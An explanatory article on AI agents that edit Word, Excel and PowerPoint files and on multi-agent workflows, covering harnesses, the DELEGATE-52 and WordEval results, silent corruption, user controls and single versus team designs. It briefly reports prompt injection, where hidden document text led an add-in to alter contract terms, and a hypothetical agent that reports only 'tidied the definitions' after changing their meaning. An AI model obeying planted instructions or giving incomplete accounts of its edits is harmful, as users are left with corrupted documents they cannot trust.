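# Using AI agents to edit documents and run multi-agent workflows: reliability and user control

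## How AI agents work on documents

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools that, for example, read files, run programs or save changes. People now use agents to edit reports, contracts, spreadsheets and slide decks. They describe the result they want, and the agent opens the file and edits it, often with little human checking between steps. Older chat assistants returned text that the user had to paste in. According to Microsoft's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available*, when the company first shipped Copilot, its assistant for Office, the models could answer questions about a document but could not reliably operate Word or Excel. By April 2026, Copilot made multi-step edits directly in the file by default.

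### From a request to a saved file

Suppose a user has a sixty-page annual report in Word and a spreadsheet with the final sales numbers. She types, "Update the figures in section 3 and renumber the pages."

An agent's model interprets the user's request. The model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces, often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 25,000-word report comes to more than 30,000 tokens. At any one time, the model can use only what fits in its context window, which holds a fixed maximum number of tokens. The window contains the user's request, standing instructions from the product's maker, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever the agent has read from the files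 so far. If the agent has read only section 3 of a report, the model can't take the contents of section 5 into account.

A model only produces tokens, so it cannot open a file by itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file from heading 3 to heading 4". The harness, the software around the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the context window. The model then produces the next call. To update a report's figures from a spreadsheet and renumber its pages, the agent might read section 3, read the spreadsheet's summary sheet, replace "4.1 million" with "4.6 million" in a particular paragraph, update five more numbers, change the page numbering and save. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of another tool call, such as "I updated six figures and renumbered the pages". The model writes that message from what is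 in its context window, so the message is not a log of what changed in the file.

The model receives the user's request and the contents of her files in the same context window, so an agent can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in testing that hidden instructions could lead its Word add-in to alter contract terms or financial figures. The company tells users to open only trusted documents with the add-in.

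Each tool call passes through the harness before it reaches the file, so the harness is the natural place for a check. It can show the user a permission prompt or pass the call to an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company scheduled automated review as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from late October 2026.

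An AI product can run different models in the same harness. Copilot users can pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic or leave the choice to automatic routing, as Spataro (2026) explained in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it keeps the harness and memory separate from any one model family so that it can swap models. The model's name alone is therefore not enough to predict how a product will behave. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of Word editing, accordingly scored eight pairs of model and harness. One harness, OpenCode, appeared with two different models, but no model appeared in two harnesses, so the scores don't show how much the model and the harness each contributed.

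### What a Word file contains

A .docx file is a ZIP archive. Changing its extension to .zip lets anyone open it and see the smaller files inside, most of them in XML, a text format that wraps content in labelled tags. One file holds the main text, and others hold the styles, list numbering, comments, footnotes and footers. Images are in a folder of their own. Excel and PowerPoint files are built the same way.

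Word turns these parts into objects when it opens the file. In the object model that Park and colleagues describe, paragraphs, styles, fields, comments and shapes are all objects with properties, such as whether a font is bold or how far a shape is rotated.

Office programs rely on a document's native structure, meaning its real lists, formulas, styles and fields, as opposed to how the page looks. For example, the footer of a Word document normally contains a field, an instruction to print the current page number, rather than the number itself. Word works out where each page begins when it lays out the text. To renumber the pages, an agent has to change the field or the starting number of that part of the document. If it typed numerals at the bottom of each page instead, they would look right until somebody added a paragraph and pushed them out of place. Park and colleagues illustrate the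 same fault with an agent that typed bullet characters in front of lines instead of creating a list. The result looked much like the reference document, but Word could not treat the lines as a list.

### Rewriting the text or changing part of it

An agent can carry out the request by writing out the whole text again with the new numbers, or it can make a targeted change by finding and replacing only the six numbers.

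Rewriting works well enough for a short plain text, or for a passage that the user wants recast from start to finish. It is a poor choice for changing six numbers in a long report, because the model has to produce every word again, including dozens of pages that nobody asked it to change. It will copy most of them faithfully, but it may drop a "not" or slightly alter a defined term. This is silent corruption, meaning wrong or lost content in a document that still looks normal and comes with no warning. Some harnesses also convert a Word document to plain text before passing it to the model, and if the conversion drops comments, footnotes or pending revisions, a file rebuilt from that text will lack them too.

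A targeted change protects the remaining text by default because the model never regenerates it. The agent may write a short script that opens the archive and edits its parts, often using python-docx, a free programming library for Word files. Or it may work through the office program, using an add-in or a macro to edit the document's objects in Word. Some products offer both methods. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, its coding agent Codex can update an open Excel workbook through an add-in and can also run code and use local files for the same task.

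A targeted change can miss text that needs changing or alter text that doesn't. For example, "4.1 million" may appear in section 3, the executive summary and a chart label. An agent that changes only the first leaves the report inconsistent, but replacing every instance may also overwrite an identical figure for last year. Editing with code adds other risks because it bypasses Word. The XML often splits a phrase into several pieces, for instance after a formatting change, so a plain search for "4.1 million" can miss visible text. A script can also produce a file that Word cannot open. In tests by Park and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 produced an invalid document or none at all in 18.4% of all cases, though the agents chose their own editing methods, so the figure does not isolate the effect of code.

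Working through Word avoids some of this, but an edit can still affect more than the text. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, a support page for versions that could not yet add or modify comments, warned that changing a paragraph might delete the comment attached to it. The two methods also overlap. An agent that replaces a whole paragraph to correct one number is doing a small rewrite within a targeted change, and it could unintentionally alter the paragraph's other sentences, just as rewriting a whole document could alter other parts of it. When assessing a product, it helps to ask how much text the model regenerates for a small edit.

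### Several agents on one job

One agent can handle the annual report, but some products divide larger jobs among several agents. For example, one agent might research a market report, another write it and a third check it. A fourth agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request, splits it into parts, assigns them to the other three, called subagents, and combines the results.

Each subagent typically has its own context window. The researcher might read forty documents and return three pages of notes, which the orchestrator passes to the writer. Passing work, files or findings from one agent to another is called a handoff. The writer works only from the notes, so if the researcher left out a caveat, the draft will not have it either. A checker that receives only the draft can notice a total that does not add up, but it cannot find a number that the researcher misread unless it also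 has the sources to compare with the draft.

These three work in sequence, but subagents can also run in parallel. In November 2026, Microsoft gave early-access customers parallel subagents in Copilot Cowork, its agent for multi-step office tasks (Microsoft, 2026). Cowork splits a complex request among subagents, each using the model best suited to its part, and merges their output. In Microsoft's example of a competitive analysis, subagents research all the competitors at the same time and Cowork returns a single brief.

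### The main products in late 2026

Most document agents now run inside office programs. Claude for Word edits selected passages, fills templates and works through comment threads, replying to each with a note on what it changed. It shares context with Anthropic's add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, so one conversation can cover a contract and its supporting workbook. OpenAI offers a single add-in for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which is also open to free accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Word* says that complex formatting, tables and charts may need manual adjustment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* listing in Microsoft's marketplace includes native chart editing and animations among the PowerPoint features that the add-in may not yet support. Google builds its Gemini models into Docs, Sheets and Slides.

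Microsoft has gone furthest in merging the agent with the editor. Since November 2026, its Copilot app has included full Word, Excel and PowerPoint editing, with changes synced to the regular programs. Autopilot, a line of agents that Microsoft describes as autonomous and long-running, began to reach early-access customers the same month. In Word, Copilot opens with editing switched on and works in the original file instead of creating extra copies, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word*. This spares the user many near-identical versions but puts the original at risk.

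The products differ in how they show their edits. Word's Track Changes feature records each insertion and deletion as a revision that a person can accept or reject. Claude for Word has a mode that records every edit this way, but the user has to turn it on. At first, Copilot could only follow the document's existing tracking setting. In April, Hendrich (2026) announced a preview that lets Copilot turn tracking on, and Microsoft scheduled its general release for June and July. OpenAI's marketplace listing describes no tracked-changes mode for Word. The company advises users to save a copy of important work before substantial changes and to ask ChatGPT to explain larger edits before making them. Someone who needs a record of revisions can turn on Track Changes before making the request and try one paragraph first to see whether the edits appear as revisions. PowerPoint has no equivalent to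 Track Changes. In Excel, OpenAI's add-in lets the user review the changed cells.

The Word add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI present a single assistant in a sidebar. Cowork is the clearest example of an office product that runs several agents at once, and its users see one finished result.

Usage figures exist mainly for Microsoft. In July 2026 the company reported more than 30 million paid seats (licences, which may go unused) for Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in October the company gave no new user total but said daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) states that more than half of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork when its three-month preview ended in June. These figures don't distinguish editing a document from asking a question about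 one, so the amount of delegated editing remains unknown.

### Reliability and control

An agent is reliable if its work is correct, and the user has control if she can see what the agent does, direct it, stop it and reverse its changes. An agent can be reliable without giving the user control, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an agent might update all six sales figures correctly, but in the only copy of the report and with tracking off. The work is reliable, but the user has had almost no control over it. If the agent instead tracks every edit but takes the numbers from the wrong column of the spreadsheet, the user can reject each change with a click, but she will do so only if she compares the report with the spreadsheet.

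User satisfaction is weak evidence of reliability because people rate what they notice, and silent corruption is hard to notice. Microsoft reported in April that the rate of thumbs-up ratings had risen by 21% for Copilot in Word and by 65% in Excel, but these figures measure satisfaction. Measuring reliability requires comparing the output with a known correct answer or with the original file. A preservation check, for example, compares the edited file with the original to confirm that everything the user did not ask to change is unchanged. Anthropic advises against sending Claude's output to a client or counterparty without human review.

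User controls help only if people use them. "Control is non-negotiable", Microsoft wrote in the same April announcement, while listing easier previews of changes among the things it still had to improve. Before the work starts, users can ask for a plan. While the agent is working, they can follow its progress messages, approve or refuse single actions, or interrupt it. Afterwards, they can review tracked changes, undo edits or return to a saved copy. Users do not give these controls equal attention. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, and coders may behave differently from people editing contracts. Still, a plan describes the whole job in terms the user can judge, whereas a prompt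 often shows a single command with little sign of what it will do to the document.

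## Which editing work can be delegated

A user who asks an agent to change six figures in a sixty-page report will probably check those figures, but she is much less likely to reread the rest. Whether she can safely delegate the job therefore depends largely on how well the agent preserves everything she did not ask it to change. The most detailed measurements of this come from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that Microsoft Research released in April 2026. The researchers put 19 language models through long series of edits on 52 kinds of document. By the end, three of the strongest models had damaged an average of a quarter of the content. The result caused enough discussion that Microsoft published a clarification in May.

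### Testing a model by having it undo its own edits

Scoring an edited document normally means comparing it with a correct version, which an expert has to prepare for every task. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing each edit with a second instruction that reverses it.

In one test, the researchers tell the model to split an accounting ledger into separate files, one for each expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, they tell it to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so anything missing or altered is damage done by the model. Edits of this kind must record the original order, because otherwise two payments made on the same day could change places through no fault of the model.

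In symbols, s is the original document, M is the model, and x→ and x← are the forward and backward instructions. One round trip is

t = M(s; x→), then ŝ = M(t; x←)

where t is the edited document and ŝ is the reconstruction. The score is sim(s, ŝ), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the original's content has survived. The next round trip starts from ŝ instead of s and uses a different pair of instructions. After ten round trips the model has made 20 edits, and the researchers still compare the result with the very first version.

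The function sim is different for each domain. The researchers wrote programs that break a file into its elements, such as the entries in a ledger or the ingredients and steps in a recipe, and compare those. A wrong amount lowers the score, but extra spaces don't. To test each program, they deleted parts of a document and checked that the score fell at least in proportion. For example, a ledger missing 10 of its 100 entries can score at most 90%.

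Writing 52 such programs is a lot of work, so the researchers also tried general measures of similarity. They rescored 9,851 reconstructions using counts of changed characters, overlap in wording, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and language models as judges. None of these agreed closely with the specialised scores. The best was GPT 5.4 as a judge, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the documents identically. Among reconstructions within 20% of the original's length, its correlation dropped to 0.47. Judges and embeddings tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the original. A user who asks a second model whether an edited file still matches the old one is relying on the same kind of judgement.

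The full benchmark has 310 sets of files. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, or roughly three to eight pages, and usually five to ten tasks. The researchers devised the tasks by imagining who would work on the document, such as an auditor, a grant writer or a treasurer for a ledger. Each set also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of files on related topics that the tasks do not require.

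The method can't tell which half of a round trip caused an error, and a partial edit may be easier to undo than a thorough one. The researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps, and it judged that the models had at least partly attempted the instruction in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% of all steps, however, the models carried out only part of the instruction, so their scores may be slightly too high. The tasks also had to be reversible and precise, so the benchmark provides little evidence about requests that are neither, such as "make this clearer" or cutting ten pages to three.

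It also leaves out ordinary office files. Every document is plain text, and the designers chose specialised formats such as chess records, music notation and textile patterns. A model that preserves every word of a plain-text file could still damage the styles and comments in a Word document. WordEval and similar tests cover those features.

### Scores after twenty edits

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, preserving 80.9% of the content on average after 20 edits. Claude 4.6 Opus kept 73.1% and GPT 5.4 kept 71.5%. The researchers counted a model as ready for delegated work in a domain only if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits, far above all three averages.

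Python code was the clearest exception. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports an average loss of under 1% on Python files, compared with roughly 19–34% for strong models across the whole benchmark. The researchers concluded that models were ready for delegation in some domains, such as Python, but warned users not to assume that skill in one domain carries over to another.

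Even a 98% threshold may be too low for some work. A ledger of 100 entries could meet it with two entries missing or wrong. That might be tolerable in a reading list, but an accountant would have to find both errors before closing the books.

### Why the average misdescribes a single document

GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3% of the content after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had kept 94.3% of the remaining content each time, about 56% (0.943¹⁰) would have been left after ten. The loss per round trip fell from 5.7 percentage points in the first to 0.6 in the tenth.

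One reason is that each document had only five to ten tasks, so the model was often repeating earlier edits by the second half of the test. In a separate experiment, the researchers had GPT 5.4 make and reverse a single edit ten times. It ended at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied. A file that survives an edit once seems to have a fair chance of surviving it again.

Averaging probably explains some of the remaining gap. Suppose half the documents never lose anything, while the other half keep 88.6% of their content in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, as in the real test. After ten, the first half are intact and the second half are down to about 30%. The average is then 65%, although no document is close to that figure, whereas compounding 94.3% over ten round trips gives 56%.

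The researchers found that most of the damage came from score drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip, rather than from a steady decline.

| Model | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large drop in the first round trip | Runs with a large drop by the end | Share of total loss from large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
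| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 4o | 14.7% | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

About 45% of GPT 5.4's runs had no large drop. Small losses came to only about six points per run, while large ones averaged 26 points across all runs, or about 48 points in each run that had any. Someone who gives such a model a long series of edits therefore has a little under an even chance of getting her document back lightly damaged, and a little over an even chance of losing about half of it. This makes 28% a poor estimate of how much she will lose from a single document.

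A successful first edit is therefore poor evidence that the tenth will succeed. GPT 5.4 completed the first round trip without a large drop in 86% of runs, but it completed all ten without one in fewer than half. The stronger models were not much better at avoiding small errors, but their large failures came later and in fewer round trips.

The models also corrupted content, leaving it present but wrong, which is harder to spot than deletion. A user may notice that a report is four pages shorter but miss a payment that the agent has put in the wrong category. In the 38 domains where counting elements made sense, the researchers separated the two kinds of damage by comparing the counts before and after editing. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80%, 5 points of the loss are deletion and the other 15 are corruption. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the loss in the weakest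 models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet.

### What makes the loss worse

Results were worse for longer documents. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers took documents of about 10,000 tokens from five domains, including a ledger, a calendar and a spreadsheet, and cut them down to several smaller sizes. They then gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at every size, without irrelevant files.

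| Document length (tokens) | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The early scores are noisy because they cover only five domains. The 6,000-token documents did better than the 1,000-token ones after two edits, but they finished 19 points lower. The researchers estimate that each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. A sixty-page annual report has more than 30,000 tokens, three times as many as the longest document in this experiment. The experiment didn't test documents of that length, but its results give no reason to expect an improvement.

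Irrelevant files also did more harm over time. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after the first round trip, but by 6.3 points after the tenth, from 71.5% to 77.8%. People often attach a whole project folder in case something in it is useful, and a quick trial would not show the harm.

When the researchers extended the series from 20 to 100 edits by repeating the same tasks, GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7%. Its losses slowed in the second half, but none of the four models in this test stopped losing content.

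Models also had more trouble with tasks that restructure a whole document, such as splitting and merging files or sorting their contents into categories, than with local changes to particular strings of text. When a model reorganises a document, it has to find a new place for every item, and it can drop one without leaving an obvious gap. Scores were also lower when a task combined operations. The average after a single round trip fell from 94.0% for tasks with one operation to 82.6% for tasks with five. These results come from GPT 5.2 alone, and the correlations were very weak. Whether a task involved splitting or merging explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. Restructuring is a warning sign when planning a job, but a purely local edit can still go wrong.

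Documents in natural prose degraded more than repetitive ones such as chemical records, though again the differences were modest. GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% after one round trip on science and engineering files and 89.9% on everyday documents. Structured records, which include ledgers, had the second-lowest average, 91.5%, so a regular layout doesn't make a file safe. Images did far worse, with the best image models scoring around 30% after 20 edits in a small test on six photographs. That score measures visual similarity and isn't directly comparable with the text scores, but it is a good reason not to have an agent repeatedly retouch the photographs in a slide deck.

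### Whether tools prevent the damage

In the main experiment, the model wrote out the edited files in full each time. Most real agents can change documents in other ways, so the researchers also tested four OpenAI models with a basic harness that let them read, write and delete files, run Python code and declare the task finished. All four did worse with the harness, even though it let them leave irrelevant files unopened. GPT 5.4 opened only 16% of the irrelevant files, but its score still fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The older GPT 4.1 fell from 49.5% to 40.4%.

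According to the researchers, this happened because the models struggled to use the tools for precise changes. GPT 5.4 edited with code alone in 45% of cases, but in another 49% it wrote out the files itself, much as it had without tools. GPT 4.1 used code alone in only 10% of cases. The models also processed two to five times as many input tokens when they worked through the harness.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was suspicious of this result. In a Hacker News thread, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate* (2026), he described reading a file and writing it back as "just round-tripping with an extra step". He considers commands for replacing or inserting a passage essential for avoiding risky edits of the whole file, and the harness had none. He acknowledged that the better models might have used Python to replace text, but concluded that the results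 reflected the design of the harness more than the models.

His objection is strongest for small edits. A replace command, which many commercial agents have, would have left most of the file unchanged. It would help less with splitting a ledger by category, because every entry has to move. A script is better for that, and the harness allowed scripts. The averages show that giving a model the ability to run code is not enough, since it may retype the document anyway. But they mix runs that used code with runs that rewrote files, so we can't use them to estimate how much damage better tools would have prevented.

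Some newer systems take that choice away. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes an editor for research papers in LaTeX, a format in which authors write text and layout commands that a program compiles into pages. The model can change only a limited range of lines at a time. The system accepts a change only if the paper still compiles and passes a check on its supporting evidence, and otherwise restores the last good version. In a test on 192 jobs with a language model proposing the edits, every change that compiled also passed the evidence check. But even after the developers had improved the instructions, only 84.9% of the accepted changes fully fixed the intended fault, so an edit can pass both checks without being correct. The test used one model and very short articles, so it gives only a first indication of how such an editor would handle a long report.

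### Microsoft's clarification and later evidence

In its May note, Microsoft called DELEGATE-52 a stress test. The company said the study examined long series of edits with limited human intervention, whereas many real deployments involve much more oversight. It added that the study's simplified harness did not represent products built for particular workflows. The corruption measure did not include whether the model completed the task or whether a user would have been satisfied with the result.

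These are fair limits, and the last one could make scores either too low or too high. A document could score badly because of errors in a part nobody will use, or score well even though the intermediate version, which a real user would have kept, was poor. Microsoft also said that verification and specialised tools can reduce the damage in commercial systems. That is plausible, but the company sells such a system and gave no measurements of the reduction. Until it provides them, a buyer has no basis for assuming that a particular product has solved the problem.

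The models have also changed. The newest one in the study dates from March 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released successors that the published scores do not include. These later models very likely lose less content, because scores had been rising quickly. GPT 4o, from November 2024, preserved 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to a current product, but some of the patterns are more likely to have lasted. Large drops caused most of the damage in all 19 models, and irrelevant files did more harm as the edits went on in all four models tested for this. The effect of document length is less certain, because the researchers measured it only in GPT 5.4.

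Evidence from November 2026 suggests that errors still accumulate, even in programming. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests drawn from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. They completed fewer than two in five chains without missing a request or breaking something that an earlier test had covered.

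This is consistent with the good Python scores in DELEGATE-52, where the model had only to transform a short file and change it back. In a software project, each new feature depends on the earlier ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* attributes the failures to poor verification, which lets an agent overlook a mistake and build everything else on it. Asking agents to review the work helped little because they could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. Telling an agent once that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, while starting afresh without that information did not. Once someone had verified an agent's code, it was nearly as good a foundation for further work as code written by people.

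### Choosing what to hand over

The safest jobs to delegate are short and local, with results the user can check without rereading the whole document. For example, after an agent replaces a supplier's old address throughout a five-page price list, the user can search for the old address and compare the two versions to confirm that nothing else changed. Repetitive material is also promising, especially if it includes totals or other built-in checks. A ledger should add up to the same amount before and after the agent reorganises it, although the total would still match if two payments had swapped categories.

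Reorganising a long report, merging drafts from several departments and sorting a contract's clauses by topic are much riskier. These jobs move large amounts of text, which can make a simple comparison almost useless because nearly every paragraph shows up as changed. In a contract, one altered word can also matter more than a missing page. Similarity scores don't measure how much a change matters, so the user has to judge how serious an error would be.

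She can often make a risky job safer by giving the agent only the section it needs to edit, leaving out unrelated files, and asking for one type of change at a time. If the work has several stages, she can check the document after each one before continuing. This takes longer than giving all the instructions at once, but it stops an early mistake from spreading into later edits. However, an agent that sees only one section cannot keep its terms consistent with the rest of the document.

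A user deciding whether to delegate an edit should also count the time needed to check it. If she can change six figures herself in ten minutes, it makes little sense to have an agent rewrite the report and then spend an hour looking for errors it introduced. The job becomes worth delegating if the agent edits only those six figures and she can quickly confirm that the rest of the text is unchanged.

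## Choosing between one agent and several

Copilot Cowork splits up complex requests by itself, but users who set up their own workflows have to decide how many agents to use. The evidence so far favours one agent for most editing, with others added mainly to read source material or check the result.

### What another agent adds and what it costs

Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* says the main benefit of running agents in parallel is thoroughness rather than speed, because a team can cover more material than fits in one context window. Teams often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more processing.

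A separate context window also keeps irrelevant text away from the agent that does the main job. In Anthropic's example, a customer-support agent needs the status of an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. Looking up the order would add more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to its context. A subagent can read the history instead and return only the 50–100 tokens that matter. Anthropic recommends using a subagent this way when a lookup produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main job, and it is clear what the subagent should extract.

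A second agent can also check the work, since it needs the files and the list of requested changes but not the history of the editing agent's wording choices. Anthropic reports that this arrangement works well in many fields. The most common failure is that the checker approves everything after one or two tests pass. An instruction such as "compare every amount and date with the original and list all differences" is therefore safer than "make sure it's right".

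In Anthropic's tests, teams of agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicated context, exchanged messages and summarised results for one another. In one Anthropic experiment, separate subagents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed software, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Details lost in a handoff can also lead to contradictory edits. Suppose one agent narrows the definition of "Services" in a contract so that it no longer includes maintenance, but reports only that it has "tidied the definitions". The agent working on the fees clause may then leave a maintenance charge in place.

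### Five arrangements compared

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Its size depends on the version. An online summary of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* describes 180 configurations on four benchmarks, while the April 2026 preprint has 260 configurations on six. Each configuration combines a model, a benchmark and one of five arrangements, which the researchers call architectures:

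- A single agent does the whole task in one context.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to subagents, checks what they return and combines it. The subagents don't communicate with each other.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate over several rounds and settle on an answer by consensus, with no orchestrator.
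- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between subagents.

The standard teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator in designs that used one. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every architecture the same instructions and tools.

| Architecture | Success on financial analysis | Success on planning | Average success, six benchmarks | Average turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
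|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The financial benchmark consisted of questions an entry-level analyst might handle. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents, a rise of 28 percentage points. The work was easy to divide. One subagent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in turn often didn't examine any of them in enough depth.

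In the planning benchmark, agents had to craft objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting was left to do. It used up its budget on messages.

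Gains and losses elsewhere were smaller. On everyday office tasks such as handling email and calendars, teams of agents performed between 11% worse and 6% better than a single agent. The average change across all benchmarks and team architectures was −0.3%. None of the six benchmarks tested the editing of long documents, so the study is better evidence about how to divide research among agents than about how to divide a revision.

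The error figures need some care, because the paper defines amplification in two ways. The simpler measure compares failure rates. If P is the share of tasks completed successfully, then the error rate is E = 1 − P, and

task-level amplification = E(team) ÷ E(single agent)

Based on the average success rates in the table, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralised teams, the ratio was about 1.0. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, which measures how much extra work coordination failures cause. The researchers estimated it from the tokens in the agents' logs, so the 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

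The ranking still makes sense, since an orchestrator has a chance to catch a mistake, while nobody compares the outputs of independent agents before joining them. In a separate count of factual errors, architectures with some form of cross-checking had 22.7% fewer errors on average than single agents, and independent agents had 4.6% more. But trace-level amplification did not help predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, so it would be unwise to choose an architecture based on amplification alone.

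They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while the coordination overhead remains. Their full statistical model picked the best architecture for 87% of the configurations they held back to test it. However, after they corrected for having only six benchmarks, the evidence that adding agents hurts more as the single agent gets better was no longer statistically significant. The statistical model also wrongly chose the hybrid architecture for all three newer AI models they tried. The rule of thumb is also hard to apply, because few users know their agent's success rate on their own documents.

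Kim and colleagues only loosely matched compute, the amount of processing each system may use. They report the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every architecture. A centralised team spread these over nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, leaving about a quarter as much reasoning per turn. This is a fair test of how to use a fixed number of tokens, but a user willing to pay for more might get better results from a team.

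### Anthropic, Cognition and the 2025 dispute

In June 2025, two companies that build agents gave seemingly opposite advice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Claude's Research feature, in which an orchestrator sends out subagents to search in parallel. In Anthropic's internal tests, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on research tasks, according to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*.

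The forum post *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes Anthropic recommending teams of agents specifically for valuable tasks with a lot of parallel work, more information than one context window can hold, or many complex tools. Anthropic also reported that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent systems in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its co-founder Walden Yan held that reliability depends mainly on what information an agent has at each step, and much less on the number of agents. According to the notes in *Cognition / Devin*, he wanted agents to share the full record of their work, because a subagent that receives only a short message doesn't know what others have already decided and can misread its task. In an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition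 does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he compared splitting a task to a game of telephone. He gave the example of copying the game Flappy Bird with one agent making the background and another making the bird, where the two parts may not match even if each agent does a reasonable job.

Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, and if two of them return conflicting facts, the orchestrator can compare the sources. Cognition was writing about agents that change one shared product, where every edit contains decisions that the other agents need to follow. Editing a contract is more like Cognition's case, while reading through a pile of source files is more like Anthropic's.

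The division of labour may not have caused Anthropic's 90.2% gain. The team of agents used far more tokens, and in Anthropic's own analysis, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed part of the gap, though its context window would have filled up sooner. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports on 2026 research that attributes most of the apparent advantage of teams to extra compute, with important exceptions.

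Both companies have since moderated their positions. In April 2026, Cognition wrote that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the new approach, in which only one agent writes at a time, while others review its code or a larger model advises a smaller one that gets stuck. This design is largely consistent with Yan's original objection, because it keeps the decisions about the product in one place.

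Anthropic now tells developers to start with a single agent. It has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. When a job does need several agents, Anthropic advises dividing it by the information each part requires instead of by type of work. For example, the agent that writes a software feature should also write its tests, because it already has the reasoning behind each choice in its context. Anthropic's advice to start with one agent is somewhat more credible because the company earns more when customers use more tokens.

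### Two tests from 2026

Both companies were describing their own products. Two academic studies from 2026 measured coordination overhead more directly, and both found that it was high.

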